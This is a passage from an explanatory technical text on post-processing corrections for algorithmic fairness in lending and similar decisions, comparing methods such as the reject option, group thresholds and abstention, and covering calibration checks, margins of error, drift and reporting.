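This measure is harsh because a single unusual method can pull the overlap down. On the credit card data, the reject option changed 0.42% of predictions, while exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR), which trains a series of models under a fairness constraint, changed 18.41%. The overlap there could not have been much above 2%, whichever people the methods picked. The methods' accuracies were also only roughly similar. On Adult, the EGR model was right 77.0% of the time, while three of the others scored between 81.7% and 83.2%, so some of the disagreement comes from a less accurate model rather than an equally good alternative.

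The ten runs show how much a single method's results depend on chance. For each method, the table gives the average share of predictions changed and the share changed in all ten runs.

| Method | Adult: average | Adult: every run | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | 11.17% | 11.17% | 13.64% | 13.64% |
| Group thresholds | 8.57% | 8.49% | 15.98% | 13.52% |
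| Adversarial training | 11.55% | 4.15% | 16.54% | 1.51% |
| Altered training data | 11.66% | 2.40% | 24.51% | 3.25% |
| EGR | 18.89% | 0.06% | 31.12% | 29.70% |

The two post-processing methods changed the predictions of nearly the same people in each run. On Adult, EGR changed different people's predictions from run to run, but changed almost nobody's in all ten. The usual form of EGR picks at random among several trained models for each prediction, which probably explains much of this variation. But EGR was very stable on COMPAS, so developers have to measure stability on their own data.

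A stable method can still reach parity in a questionable way. On Adult, the reject option cut the selection rate for men from 27.9% to 9.3% and left the rate for women at 8.8%. The model trained on altered data accepted 17.4% of men and 17.9% of women. The two were about equally accurate (82.3% and 81.7%) and about equally close to parity, but the reject option accepted roughly half as many people. A standard reject option also promotes members of the disadvantaged group, but this version evidently promoted no women, and the disadvantaged group's rate didn't change on COMPAS, Bank Marketing or the Dutch data either.

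### Five questions about a correction

Krco and colleagues propose that developers answer five questions before choosing between corrections that look equally good. The table gives the answers for two ways of bringing the twenty applicants to parity, whose expected accuracies are 72.3% and 72.2%. The first makes two promotions and two demotions. The second also promotes the B applicant at 0.34 and lets the A applicant at 0.65 keep the loan.

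To answer the last two questions, we need some facts about people besides their scores. Suppose half of each group is under 30, namely the A applicants at 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, and the B applicants at 0.34, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

| Question | Two promotions, two demotions | Three promotions, one demotion |
|---|---|---|
| How many predictions changed? | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| In which direction? | 2 people gain a loan, 2 lose one | 3 gain a loan, 1 loses one |
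| What share of each group does the lender now accept? | 40% | 50% |
| What kind of people did it affect? | 1 under 30, 3 older | 2 under 30, 2 older |
| Does a gap remain inside smaller groups? | Under 30: 40% of A, none of B | Under 30: 40% of A, 20% of B |

Judging by accuracy and the overall gap, the lender would have no reason to prefer either plan, but the plans differ by two loans and in how they affect young people in B.

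In the real Adult data, over 37% of the changes made by EGR and 15% of those made by altering the training data widened the gap. Among people younger than 26, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's stayed below 0.5 under almost every method, even though the overall ratio was about 0.9. The reject option did slightly better.

### Choosing among near-equal models

A developer can usually find many models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) examines how much fairness a developer gains by deliberately searching the set, and whose predictions change as a result.

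They describe each model by the people whose predictions differ from those of the Bayes-optimal classifier. A model belongs to the set if the flip costs of those people, added up and divided by the size of the population, stay within a tolerance ε. If the developer picks a model from the set at random and the population is large, a person's chance of a changed prediction depends only on their flip cost w:

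chance of a flip = 1 / (1 + e^(C × w))

C falls as the tolerance ε grows. In a large population with the same mix of scores as the twenty applicants, C = 10 corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.8 points of accuracy. At that tolerance, about 27% of the models would flip the prediction for a person who scores 0.45 or 0.55, about 5% would flip it for someone at 0.65, and about one in 8,000 would flip it for someone at 0.95.

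Picking at random does little for fairness because it flips people near the threshold in both groups and in both directions. In this population, it would narrow the 40-point gap by about 6 points on average, while choosing the flips deliberately would narrow it by about 16 for the same loss of accuracy. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. On German Credit and a health insurance dataset, the fairest model in the set reached parity while losing less than half a point of accuracy. On Adult, reaching parity meant losing slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random were much less fair.

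Deliberately searching for a fair model also changes whose predictions are flipped. The search favours flips in the smaller group because each one closes more of the gap. On German Credit, random models changed the predictions of 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men, while the model that reached parity changed those of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. The German Credit file doesn't reliably record sex, so these figures illustrate the effect of group size but aren't good evidence about women. On Adult, random models flipped the larger group more often because more of its members were near the threshold, and optimising for parity evened this out.

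Dai and colleagues treat a high flip rate as a form of inequity, because it exposes a group to arbitrary decisions. Whether the flips hurt the group depends on their direction. If the smaller group is disadvantaged, its members get loans they would otherwise have been denied, but if it is advantaged, its members lose loans at a high rate. Dai and colleagues also caution that their set includes every possible list of flips. Real searches cover only a few kinds of model and may flip different people.

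### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to making one group worse off when nobody gains from it. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can change the least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If the false alarms reach an unacceptable level before the groups are equal, and developers still require equality, they close the rest of the gap by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients, without any benefit to Black patients.

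Meeting a fairness target can make the better-off group worse off, which Mittelstadt and colleagues trace to how developers choose models. A fairness target requires equal rates but doesn't set their level, so developers take whichever equal rates lose the least accuracy. That usually means flipping uncertain predictions in both groups instead of raising the worse-off group's rate to match the better-off group's. When they ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360, the gaps closed partly because the better-off group did worse. Fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, so readers can't see when this has happened.

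The lender's budget determines whether its demotions are levelling down. If it can make only eight loans, rejecting the A applicants at 0.55 and 0.65 frees two loans for the B applicants at 0.45 and 0.40. If it can make ten, it could have lent to those two B applicants without the demotions, which then help nobody.

A lender with enough money can avoid demotions by only promoting applicants. For the twenty applicants, this takes four promotions, which lose 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.32 + 0.40 = 1.02 correct predictions, compared with 0.70 for the usual two promotions and two demotions.

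The promotion-only rule adds 0.32 to the loss, which is 1.6 points of accuracy, but two people in A keep their loans and two more people in B receive one. Almost all of the added loss comes from one substitution. Promoting the B applicant at 0.30 instead of demoting the A applicant at 0.55 adds 0.30, while promoting the B applicant at 0.34 instead of demoting the A applicant at 0.65 adds only 0.02. A lender that can't accept the full added loss could still make the second substitution with almost no effect on accuracy.

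Promotions can do harm too. The extra loans are risky, and a default can damage the borrower as well as the lender. In medicine, a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge.

They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. For example, the lender could require a selection rate of at least 40% in both groups.

| Rule | Flips | Accuracy | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
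|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, least accuracy lost | 2 promotions, 2 demotions | 72.3% | 40% | 40% |
| Parity, promotions only | 4 promotions | 70.7% | 60% | 60% |
| Minimum rate of 40% | 2 promotions | 74.3% | 60% | 40% |

Group B gets the same loans under the minimum rate as under the most accurate route to parity. Under the minimum rate, group A keeps two more loans and accuracy is 2.0 points higher. If the lender has money for ten loans, the only reason to prefer parity is a belief that equality matters for its own sake or for its wider effects.

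Those wider effects can matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where a group holds an entrenched advantage in something scarce, such as funding for men's college sports that no college could afford to extend to everyone. They also accept it as a temporary protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing any marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. They contrast that protest with the decision by Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public pools instead of desegregating them. A minimum rate also leaves the lender with a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.67, short of the conventional 0.8.

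### Leaving decisions to chance

Corrections for equalised odds usually need some randomness, as in the worked example with four flip probabilities. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) studied how the two-threshold version affects individual borrowers. This version gives borrowers who score between the thresholds a fixed chance of a loan. They fitted it to the US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used.

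White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 each had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one at 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant at 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one at 25. The possible chances also differed by group. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, but no white applicant did, and no Black applicant had a 50% chance. Small and colleagues call a rule fair in "individual odds" if every chance of acceptance that is possible for one group is also possible for the others.

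Their solution replaces the fixed chance with one that rises with the score. In its simplest form, with thresholds t₀ and t₁ and a fixed chance p, the new chance follows two straight lines:

from 0 at t₀ to p at the point t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀)

from p at that point to 1 at t₁

Suppose the thresholds are 20 and 40 and p is 0.25. The fixed rule gives everyone in between a 25% chance. Under the new rule, an applicant at 30 has a 17% chance and one at 39 has an 85% chance. The average across the range is still 25%, but applicants aren't spread evenly over it, so the thresholds and p need refitting to keep the error rates equal. (The paper's formula for the lower line contains a misprint that makes the probabilities negative.)

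Small and colleagues tried this curve and three smoother ones. Accuracy within each group changed by at most 0.016 percentage points, and the error rates stayed practically equal. The white applicant at 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25.

The improvement didn't reach Hispanic applicants. They kept a single threshold of 30, because the score predicted repayment least well for them at the chosen error rates. A score just below 30 still meant certain rejection and 30 meant certain acceptance, so the rule as a whole fails the paper's test of individual odds.

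Decisions still involve chance after smoothing, so two people with identical scores can get different answers. This is easier to defend than giving the same odds to people with very different scores. A lender that has to randomise should draw once for each applicant and store the result, so that nobody can improve their chances by applying again. A lender aiming for equal selection rates or equal opportunity can avoid almost all randomisation by using fixed thresholds.

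### The burden on borderline cases

Fixed thresholds put the whole burden on people who score near them, because flipping those people loses the least accuracy. Krco and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested mainly changed predictions for the people the original model was least confident about. Among the twenty applicants, the A applicant at 0.65 loses a loan for the sake of parity, while the A applicant at 0.95 gives up nothing. The applicant who loses the loan didn't cause the gap and is more likely to repay than the B applicant at 0.40 who gains one.

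Spreading the burden more widely would be worse. If the lender demoted two accepted members of A at random, it would turn away 1.55 good borrowers on average, compared with 1.20 if it demoted the applicants whose repayment probabilities are 0.55 and 0.65. Random demotions would also sometimes fall on people who were almost certain to repay.

This answers the complaint that the lender picked the wrong people, but it gives the applicant at 0.65 no reason specific to their case. Whatever legal claim that applicant may have, the lender could offer something better than a cut-off, such as a reason for the decision or a second look. Three methods partly do this.

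### Would a different group label have changed the answer?

Lohia and colleagues choose people by how much the model's treatment of them depends on their group. Their method needs no true labels:

1. Take unlabelled records of people in the disadvantaged group.
2. Score each person twice, once with their real group label and once with the advantaged group's label.
3. Subtract the first score from the second. This is the person's individual bias.
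4. Mark the people with the highest individual bias, choosing the cut-off so that the group target is met.
5. Train a second model, called a detector, to recognise people like those marked.
6. When the detector recognises a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, give them the prediction they would have received with the other label. Leave everyone else alone.

Suppose the model gives an applicant in group B a score of 0.45, but 0.58 when the group label on the same record is changed to A. If the detector flags this applicant, the lender accepts them, and nobody in A loses a loan as a result. An applicant whose score rises only from 0.40 to 0.44 is still rejected. The lender can tell the accepted applicant that the model would have approved them if they had been in group A.

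Lohia and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with two protected attributes per dataset, over 25 random splits of the data. It reduced disparate impact on all six tasks and preserved balanced accuracy better than the reject option or equalised odds correction. The reject option came closer to equal selection rates on five of the six tasks, but it and the equalised odds correction sometimes increased individual bias, which the new method never did.

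The test works only if the model takes group as an input. Otherwise, changing the group label doesn't change the score, even when other features such as neighbourhood stand in for group. If the scores are calibrated in each group, part of the difference between an applicant's two scores may reflect a real difference in repayment. Promoting such an applicant still lowers expected accuracy, although the reason for choosing them is better.

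### Changing as few people as possible

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, limit the number of changed predictions directly. Insurers, for instance, may have had experts check a pricing model in detail, and every change weakens the value of those checks. The method trains a small network that gives each person a ratio r, and multiplies the log-odds of the original score by it:

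corrected log-odds = r × original log-odds

A ratio of 1 changes nothing. Training balances accuracy, a fairness goal, and a penalty of (r − 1)² for moving the ratio r away from 1. The fairness goal uses an adversary like the one in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, here trained to predict people's group from the corrected scores. The lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

The penalty works almost like a count of flips. The log-odds are negative below a score of 0.5 and positive above it, so a prediction flips only if r is below zero. Every flip therefore carries a penalty of at least 1, whether the original score was 0.45 or 0.05. Only the accuracy objective, not the penalty, steers flips towards people with borderline scores.

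On Law School and COMPAS, with race as the group, Di Gennaro and colleagues' method changed fewer predictions than its rivals at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. It traded accuracy for fairness better than the group-blind version of Xian and Zhao's method on Law School and equally well on COMPAS, but the version that uses group membership did better than it on both. The evidence is thin, because the researchers used only two datasets and three runs per setting, and they compared models within fairly wide bands of accuracy and fairness. They also found that a simple decision tree was more accurate at describing whose predictions changed under their method than under the others, which would make the changes easier to explain.

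The smallest set of flips that reaches parity may not lose the least accuracy. For the forty applicants, four promotions are enough, but the most accurate way to reach parity takes six flips.

### Passing hard cases to a person

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, let the system decline to decide and hand some cases to a human. They use past records with known outcomes to solve an integer programme, a type of optimisation problem in which each choice is a yes or a no. For every person, the programme chooses whether to abstain and, if not, whether to flip the prediction. It minimises errors among the cases it decides, subject to three limits:

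- The gap between groups stays within a tolerance.
- The share of cases passed to humans stays below a maximum in each group.
- The error rate in each group, among decided cases, is no higher than before. Yin and colleagues call this "no harm".

Abstaining alone often isn't enough to meet the fairness target. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier accepts 30% of one group and 70% of the other, and the system may pass 10% of each group to humans. If everyone it passes on from the better-off group would have been accepted, that group's rate falls to 60%. The system then has to flip predictions for 20% of the group to reduce the gap to 10 points.

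Several solutions are often equally good, because swapping the treatment of two people with the same group, outcome and prediction changes nothing in the programme. Yin and colleagues break these ties by confidence. The system sends the least confident cases, those closest to the threshold, to a human instead of flipping them. It flips the next least confident and leaves the rest alone.

The guarantee of no harm is limited because the programme uses the true outcomes, so it can flip wrong predictions into right ones. Yin and colleagues prove that it can always meet equal opportunity and equalised odds without abstaining, for example by flipping every mistake. A lender can't do this for new applicants, whose outcomes aren't known yet, so two neural networks are trained to imitate the programme's choices. If the original scores already contain all the useful information, the networks' flips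 can't raise accuracy on average, and only abstaining can protect the error rates. On test data for Adult, COMPAS and Law School, the method narrowed gaps more than two earlier abstention methods and lost less accuracy, though accuracy still fell slightly in a few cases.

Reviewing cases by hand can take a lot of staff time. The experiments allowed abstention rates of up to 30%, so a lender with 10,000 applicants might have to review 3,000 of them. Yin and colleagues didn't test what human reviewers would decide, and their measure of the gap counts anyone the system refers to a reviewer as not accepted. In their example, if reviewers approved everyone referred to them from the better-off group, that group's rate would rise from 40% to 50% and the gap would double to 20 points. A lender that uses this method has to measure the gap again after its staff have decided.

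## Testing flipped predictions before and during use

A rule for flipping predictions can achieve exact parity on the records a lender used to build it and still leave a wide gap among the next thousand applicants. It can also reduce accuracy far more than the lender estimated for the flips. These problems have different causes, so the lender has to test the scores first, then the fitted rule, and then the rule again at regular intervals during use.

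### Calibration in each group

The first check is to sort the people in each group into narrow score bands, such as 0.40 to 0.45, and compare each band's average score with the share who were truly positive. This requires labelled records that were not used to train the model. The check might show, for example, that group A's applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 repay 10 percentage points more often than their scores imply, while group B's scores are accurate.

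| Flip | Cost according to the scores | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demote A 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Promote B 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Promote B 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demote A 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Promote B 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A lender that trusts the scores makes the first four flips and loses 1.10 correct predictions instead of the 0.70 it expected. Promoting the B applicant at 0.34 instead of demoting the A applicant at 0.65 would have reduced the loss to 0.92. Both choices bring the demographic parity gap to zero, so measuring the gap can't reveal the fault in the scores. The fault shows up in the calibration table, and later when accuracy falls by 5.5 points instead of the expected 3.5.

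A group's average score can be accurate even when the scores used to choose flips are wrong. Suppose 1,000 accepted applicants in A all have a 70% chance of repaying, but the model gives half of them 0.55 and the other half 0.85. The average score is exactly right. If the lender rejects people scored 0.55, it expects to lose 0.10 correct predictions per flip but loses 0.40 on average. Choosing the flips with the smallest predicted loss tends to pick people whose scores err towards 0.5, so errors that cancel out across the group don't cancel out among the flips. Scores therefore also need to be checked within narrow score bands. A band needs about 400 people for its observed repayment rate to be accurate to within 5 points, and even that leaves an uncertainty of 0.10 either way in the loss per flip.

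Lenders also have no repayment records for the people they promote, because the base classifier rejects those people. A lender can lend to a small random sample of rejected applicants before launch, or it can use the promotions as a test. If it promotes 1,000 people in B with an average score of 0.425, about 425 should repay, give or take 31. If 550 repay, B's scores are too low.

The remedy is to recalibrate each group's scores before choosing any flips. According to *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022), thresholds fitted to scores that are calibrated within each group give the most accurate fair classifier possible from those scores. The proof treats a person's score and group as the only information about them, so the correction becomes an ordinary search for the best fair classifier. For uncalibrated scores, the paper gives only an upper bound on the loss in accuracy,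 and this bound grows with the average error in the scores.

### Separate data for fitting and measuring

A lender that fits thresholds and measures the gap on the same people will usually see too small a gap, because the thresholds have been fitted to the peculiarities of that sample. The gap then meets the target on the fitting data but misses it on new data. To detect this, Jiang and Dobriban trained their model on 30% of the records, fitted the correction on 35% and measured the result on the other 35%. Across their 50 random splits of COMPAS, the gap in selection rates after correction averaged 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 3, so a single split could easily have shown a gap of 2 points or 8.

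A procedure that fits the most accurate rule within a tolerance usually stops at its edge, so the gap on new data will exceed the limit about half the time by chance alone. In the CelebA experiments of Chen and colleagues, the average test gap exceeded the tolerance on two of the six tasks when the tolerance was 10 points, on three when it was 5, and on all six when it was 1. A lender that has promised a gap of at most 5 points should therefore fit its rule to a tighter limit.

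Chen and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, their method's accuracy falls short of the best possible at the chosen tolerance by at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the errors in the estimated chances of a positive label and of group membership, and the other shrinks as the validation set grows. The fairness gap exceeds the tolerance by at most an amount that depends on the size of the validation set but not on the errors in the estimates. Quadrupling the validation set roughly halves that amount.

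The theorem gives no figures for a particular lender, because its constants depend on unknown features of the data. It also assumes that everyone's score is at least some fixed distance from 0.5, but the predictions a lender most wants to flip are those for people with scores near 0.5.

The COMPAS rules, which had tolerances of 10, 5 and 1 points, missed their targets on test data. The validation and test sets had only 1,056 people each. Chen and colleagues attribute the misses to the small validation set, and simple arithmetic supports this explanation.

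### How many people it takes to measure a gap

A selection rate measured on a sample differs by chance from the rate among all future applicants. For a gap between two groups, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( s_A(1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/n_B )

Here, s is a group's selection rate and n is the number of its members in the sample. With 500 people per group and selection rates near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0005 + 0.0005), or about 6 percentage points.

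| People in each group | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±6.2 points |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 19,200 | ±1.0 point |

If the COMPAS validation set had been split equally between the two racial groups, each would have had 528 people, and the margin of error on the gap between them would have been about 6 points, wider than two of the three tolerances. The gap in the test set also had a margin of error, so the two gaps could differ by 8 or 9 points through chance alone.

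With 500 people per group, a lender can't confirm that the gap is within a 5-point tolerance, since even a measured gap of zero is consistent with a true gap of 6 points. Increasing group A to 10,000 people while B stays at 500 only reduces the margin of error to 4.5 points. Equal opportunity requires even more data because it compares only people who are truly positive. If a fifth of each group is truly positive and true positive rates are near 50%, measuring the gap to within a point takes about 96,000 people per group.

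A lender should also record which group the gap favors. The size alone doesn't show whether a correction has overshot, as the reject option did in the experiments of Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues. Sampling error also makes the average size of the gap greater than zero even when the correction is perfect. If two groups' true selection rates are both 50%, the rates in samples of 500 people per group will differ by 2.5 points on average, although the gaps would average zero if their signs were kept.

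### One fixed rule or a new solution for each batch

A lender could choose the best flips separately for each batch of applicants instead of fitting thresholds once. This meets a parity target almost exactly, as optimal swapping did on four of the five datasets in the 2025 experiment. The exception was German Credit, which has 1,000 records and only 200 people in each test set, so a single flip in the smaller group moves the gap by at least one percentage point.

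The drawback is that one person's outcome depends on who else applied. Suppose the B applicant with a score of 0.34 had scored 0.36. Promoting that person would then lose 0.28 correct predictions, less than the 0.30 lost by demoting the A applicant at 0.65. The best four flips would include the B applicant instead of the A applicant, who would keep the loan because a stranger scored 0.02 higher, and a lender would find that hard to explain.

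Solving each batch separately also removes gaps that are due to chance. If both groups have a true selection rate of 50% and 50 people from each apply every week, the weekly gap will average about 8 points in one direction or the other. The lender would flip about four predictions a week to correct an imbalance that would largely even out over the year.

A fixed rule gives the same decision to everyone with the same score and group and works when applications arrive one at a time, but the gap between groups will vary from batch to batch. Solving each batch separately suits a yearly admissions round, where applicants already compete for a fixed number of places. For a lender that takes applications all year, fixed thresholds are usually better, provided the lender refits them when conditions change.

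### When base rates or applicants change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens to a fixed rule when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that within each group, people who repay still look the same to the model as before, and so do people who don't. True and false positive rates then stay the same, and a rule that met equalised odds or equal opportunity continues to meet it. Selection rates do change:

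change in a group's selection rate = change in its base rate × (TPR − FPR)

After the correction for parity, TPR − FPR is 48 points in A and 42 in B. In a large population with the same mix of scores as the twenty applicants, a rise of 10 points in B's base rate would lift B's selection rate by 4.2 points. If A's base rate also fell by 10 points, the gap in selection rates would reach 9 points in B's favour without any change by the lender.

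Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful rule can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift in base rates only if both groups' selection rates change by the same amount. Their formula doesn't support a remark in the paper implying that parity also survives whenever base rates change in proportion. In their simulation, the demographic parity gap of an unchanged classifier ranged from near zero to over 20 points as base rates moved, while the equalised odds gap stayed around 3 points.

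They also show how to refit without waiting for new labels:

1. Use old labelled records to calculate each group's true and false positive rates.
2. Measure each group's selection rate among recent applicants.
3. Estimate the new base rate as (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).
4. Multiply the odds of every score in the group by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones.
5. Choose new group thresholds using the corrected scores.

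If B's base rate rises from 38.9% to 48.9%, step 4 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a score of 0.40 becomes 0.50. Promoting that applicant then no longer reduces accuracy.

In a simulation where the two groups' base rates of 30% and 50% were swapped, the unadjusted model left a parity gap of 10.6 points. Refitting the thresholds alone cut the gap to 2.3 points. Correcting the scores as well cut it to 2.0, but that further drop was well within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%, and the equalised odds gap, here the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, grew from 3 points to 15. The average parity gap fell below 5 points with about 500 recent applicants per group.

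On the Adult data, when base rates were 20% and 25%, the same method cut the gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. When they were 15% and 40%, it cut the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The starting gaps come from an uncorrected model, so they don't show how quickly a correction wears off. The researchers created the shifts by resampling the data, which guaranteed that their central assumption held.

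A threshold that meets a fairness target in testing often won't meet it once the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the lender advertises to group B and gains ten more B applicants, all with scores of 0.20. The scores are still calibrated, but the threshold of 0.345 now accepts 4 of 20 people in B instead of 4 of 10, and the gap in acceptance rates grows from zero to 20 points. B's expected true positive rate falls from 65.6% to 43.3%, so this kind of change would break equal opportunity as well.

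The best long-run evidence comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tracked the models every quarter for ten years, over nearly 1.6 million operations. They left one version of the models unchanged and updated the other, usually by recalibrating it on recent cases, whenever an alarm showed that calibration across all patients had worsened.

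Without updating, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Updating returned the gap to about its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and had no effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also developed an accuracy gap between Black and White patients, and updating improved predictions for both groups without closing it. Updating improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap became larger than it would have been without updating. Davis and colleagues think this happened because men had ten times as many operations as women and so dominated the updates.

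None of these models had a fairness correction, so the study can't show how long one lasts. It is strong evidence that gaps can change over a few years, and that a lender should check and recalibrate each group separately.

| What changed | How it shows | Wait for true labels? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Selection rates move, but calibration holds | No | Refit the thresholds |
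| Base rates | Selection rates move, and later one group's scores are all too high or all too low | Not to start | Correct that group's scores, then refit |
| What a score means | Calibration fails, sometimes with no change in selection rates | Yes | Recalibrate or retrain, then refit |

The last kind is the slowest to detect. In a recession, applicants may have the same records and scores as before while fewer of them repay, and a lender learns this only as loans go bad.

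The margin of error is a sensible threshold for refitting. With 2,000 applicants per group each quarter, a rule fitted for parity should produce a gap within 3.1 points of zero in about 19 quarters out of 20. A lender that refits only when the gap exceeds that will do so unnecessarily about once every five years. Refitting after every small movement would mostly respond to chance variation and change people's outcomes for no reason.

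### A one-page report

The people who approve a correction need to see its effects on one page. The form below covers the usual correction for the twenty applicants. Gaps are A's rate minus B's, in percentage points. Figures that depend on repayment are expected values calculated from the scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.5 for everyone | 0.655 for A, 0.345 for B |
| Selection rates, A and B | 60%, 20% | 40%, 40% |
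| Demographic parity gap, with 95% margin | 40 ± 39 | 0 ± 43 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 75.8% | 72.3% (change −3.5 ± 19) |
| Accuracy, group A | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, group B | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| Promotions | – | 2 in B, none in A |
| Demotions | – | 2 in A, none in B |
| **Got worse:** gap in precision | −7.5 | 22.5 |
| **Got worse:** gap in false omission rates | −2.4 | 14.3 |
| Improved: gap in true positive rates | 38.6 | −4.5 |
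| Improved: gap in false positive rates | 26.1 | −11.1 |
| Accuracy below the best possible curve at the same gap | 0 | 0 |
| Data | Fitted and measured on the same 20 people | Calibration assumed, not tested |

Among these twenty people, the gap after correction is exactly zero. The lender can infer almost nothing about future applicants from this result, as the margins of error show, and with ten people per group the margins are also rough. The margin on the change in accuracy comes entirely from the four flipped predictions, because the other sixteen stay the same. If a method's flips vary between training runs, the lender should report averages over several runs.

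The rows for measures that got worse are easy to leave out, because corrections rarely target those measures. When Jiang and Dobriban corrected for demographic parity alone, the gap in false omission rates rose from 3 points to 9 on COMPAS and from 8 to 15 on the five-group version of ACSIncome.

A single number such as F1DP is a poor substitute for the form, because it fixes in advance how much accuracy a point of gap is worth and hides what the correction did. Suppose the lender rejects the four A applicants with scores of 0.55 to 0.85 without promoting anyone. Accuracy falls to 67.8%, the gap closes, and F1DP is 0.81. If the lender instead makes the first three of the usual flips, accuracy is 73.8%, the gap is 10 points, and F1DP is again 0.81. Four people get loans under the first correction and nine under the second.
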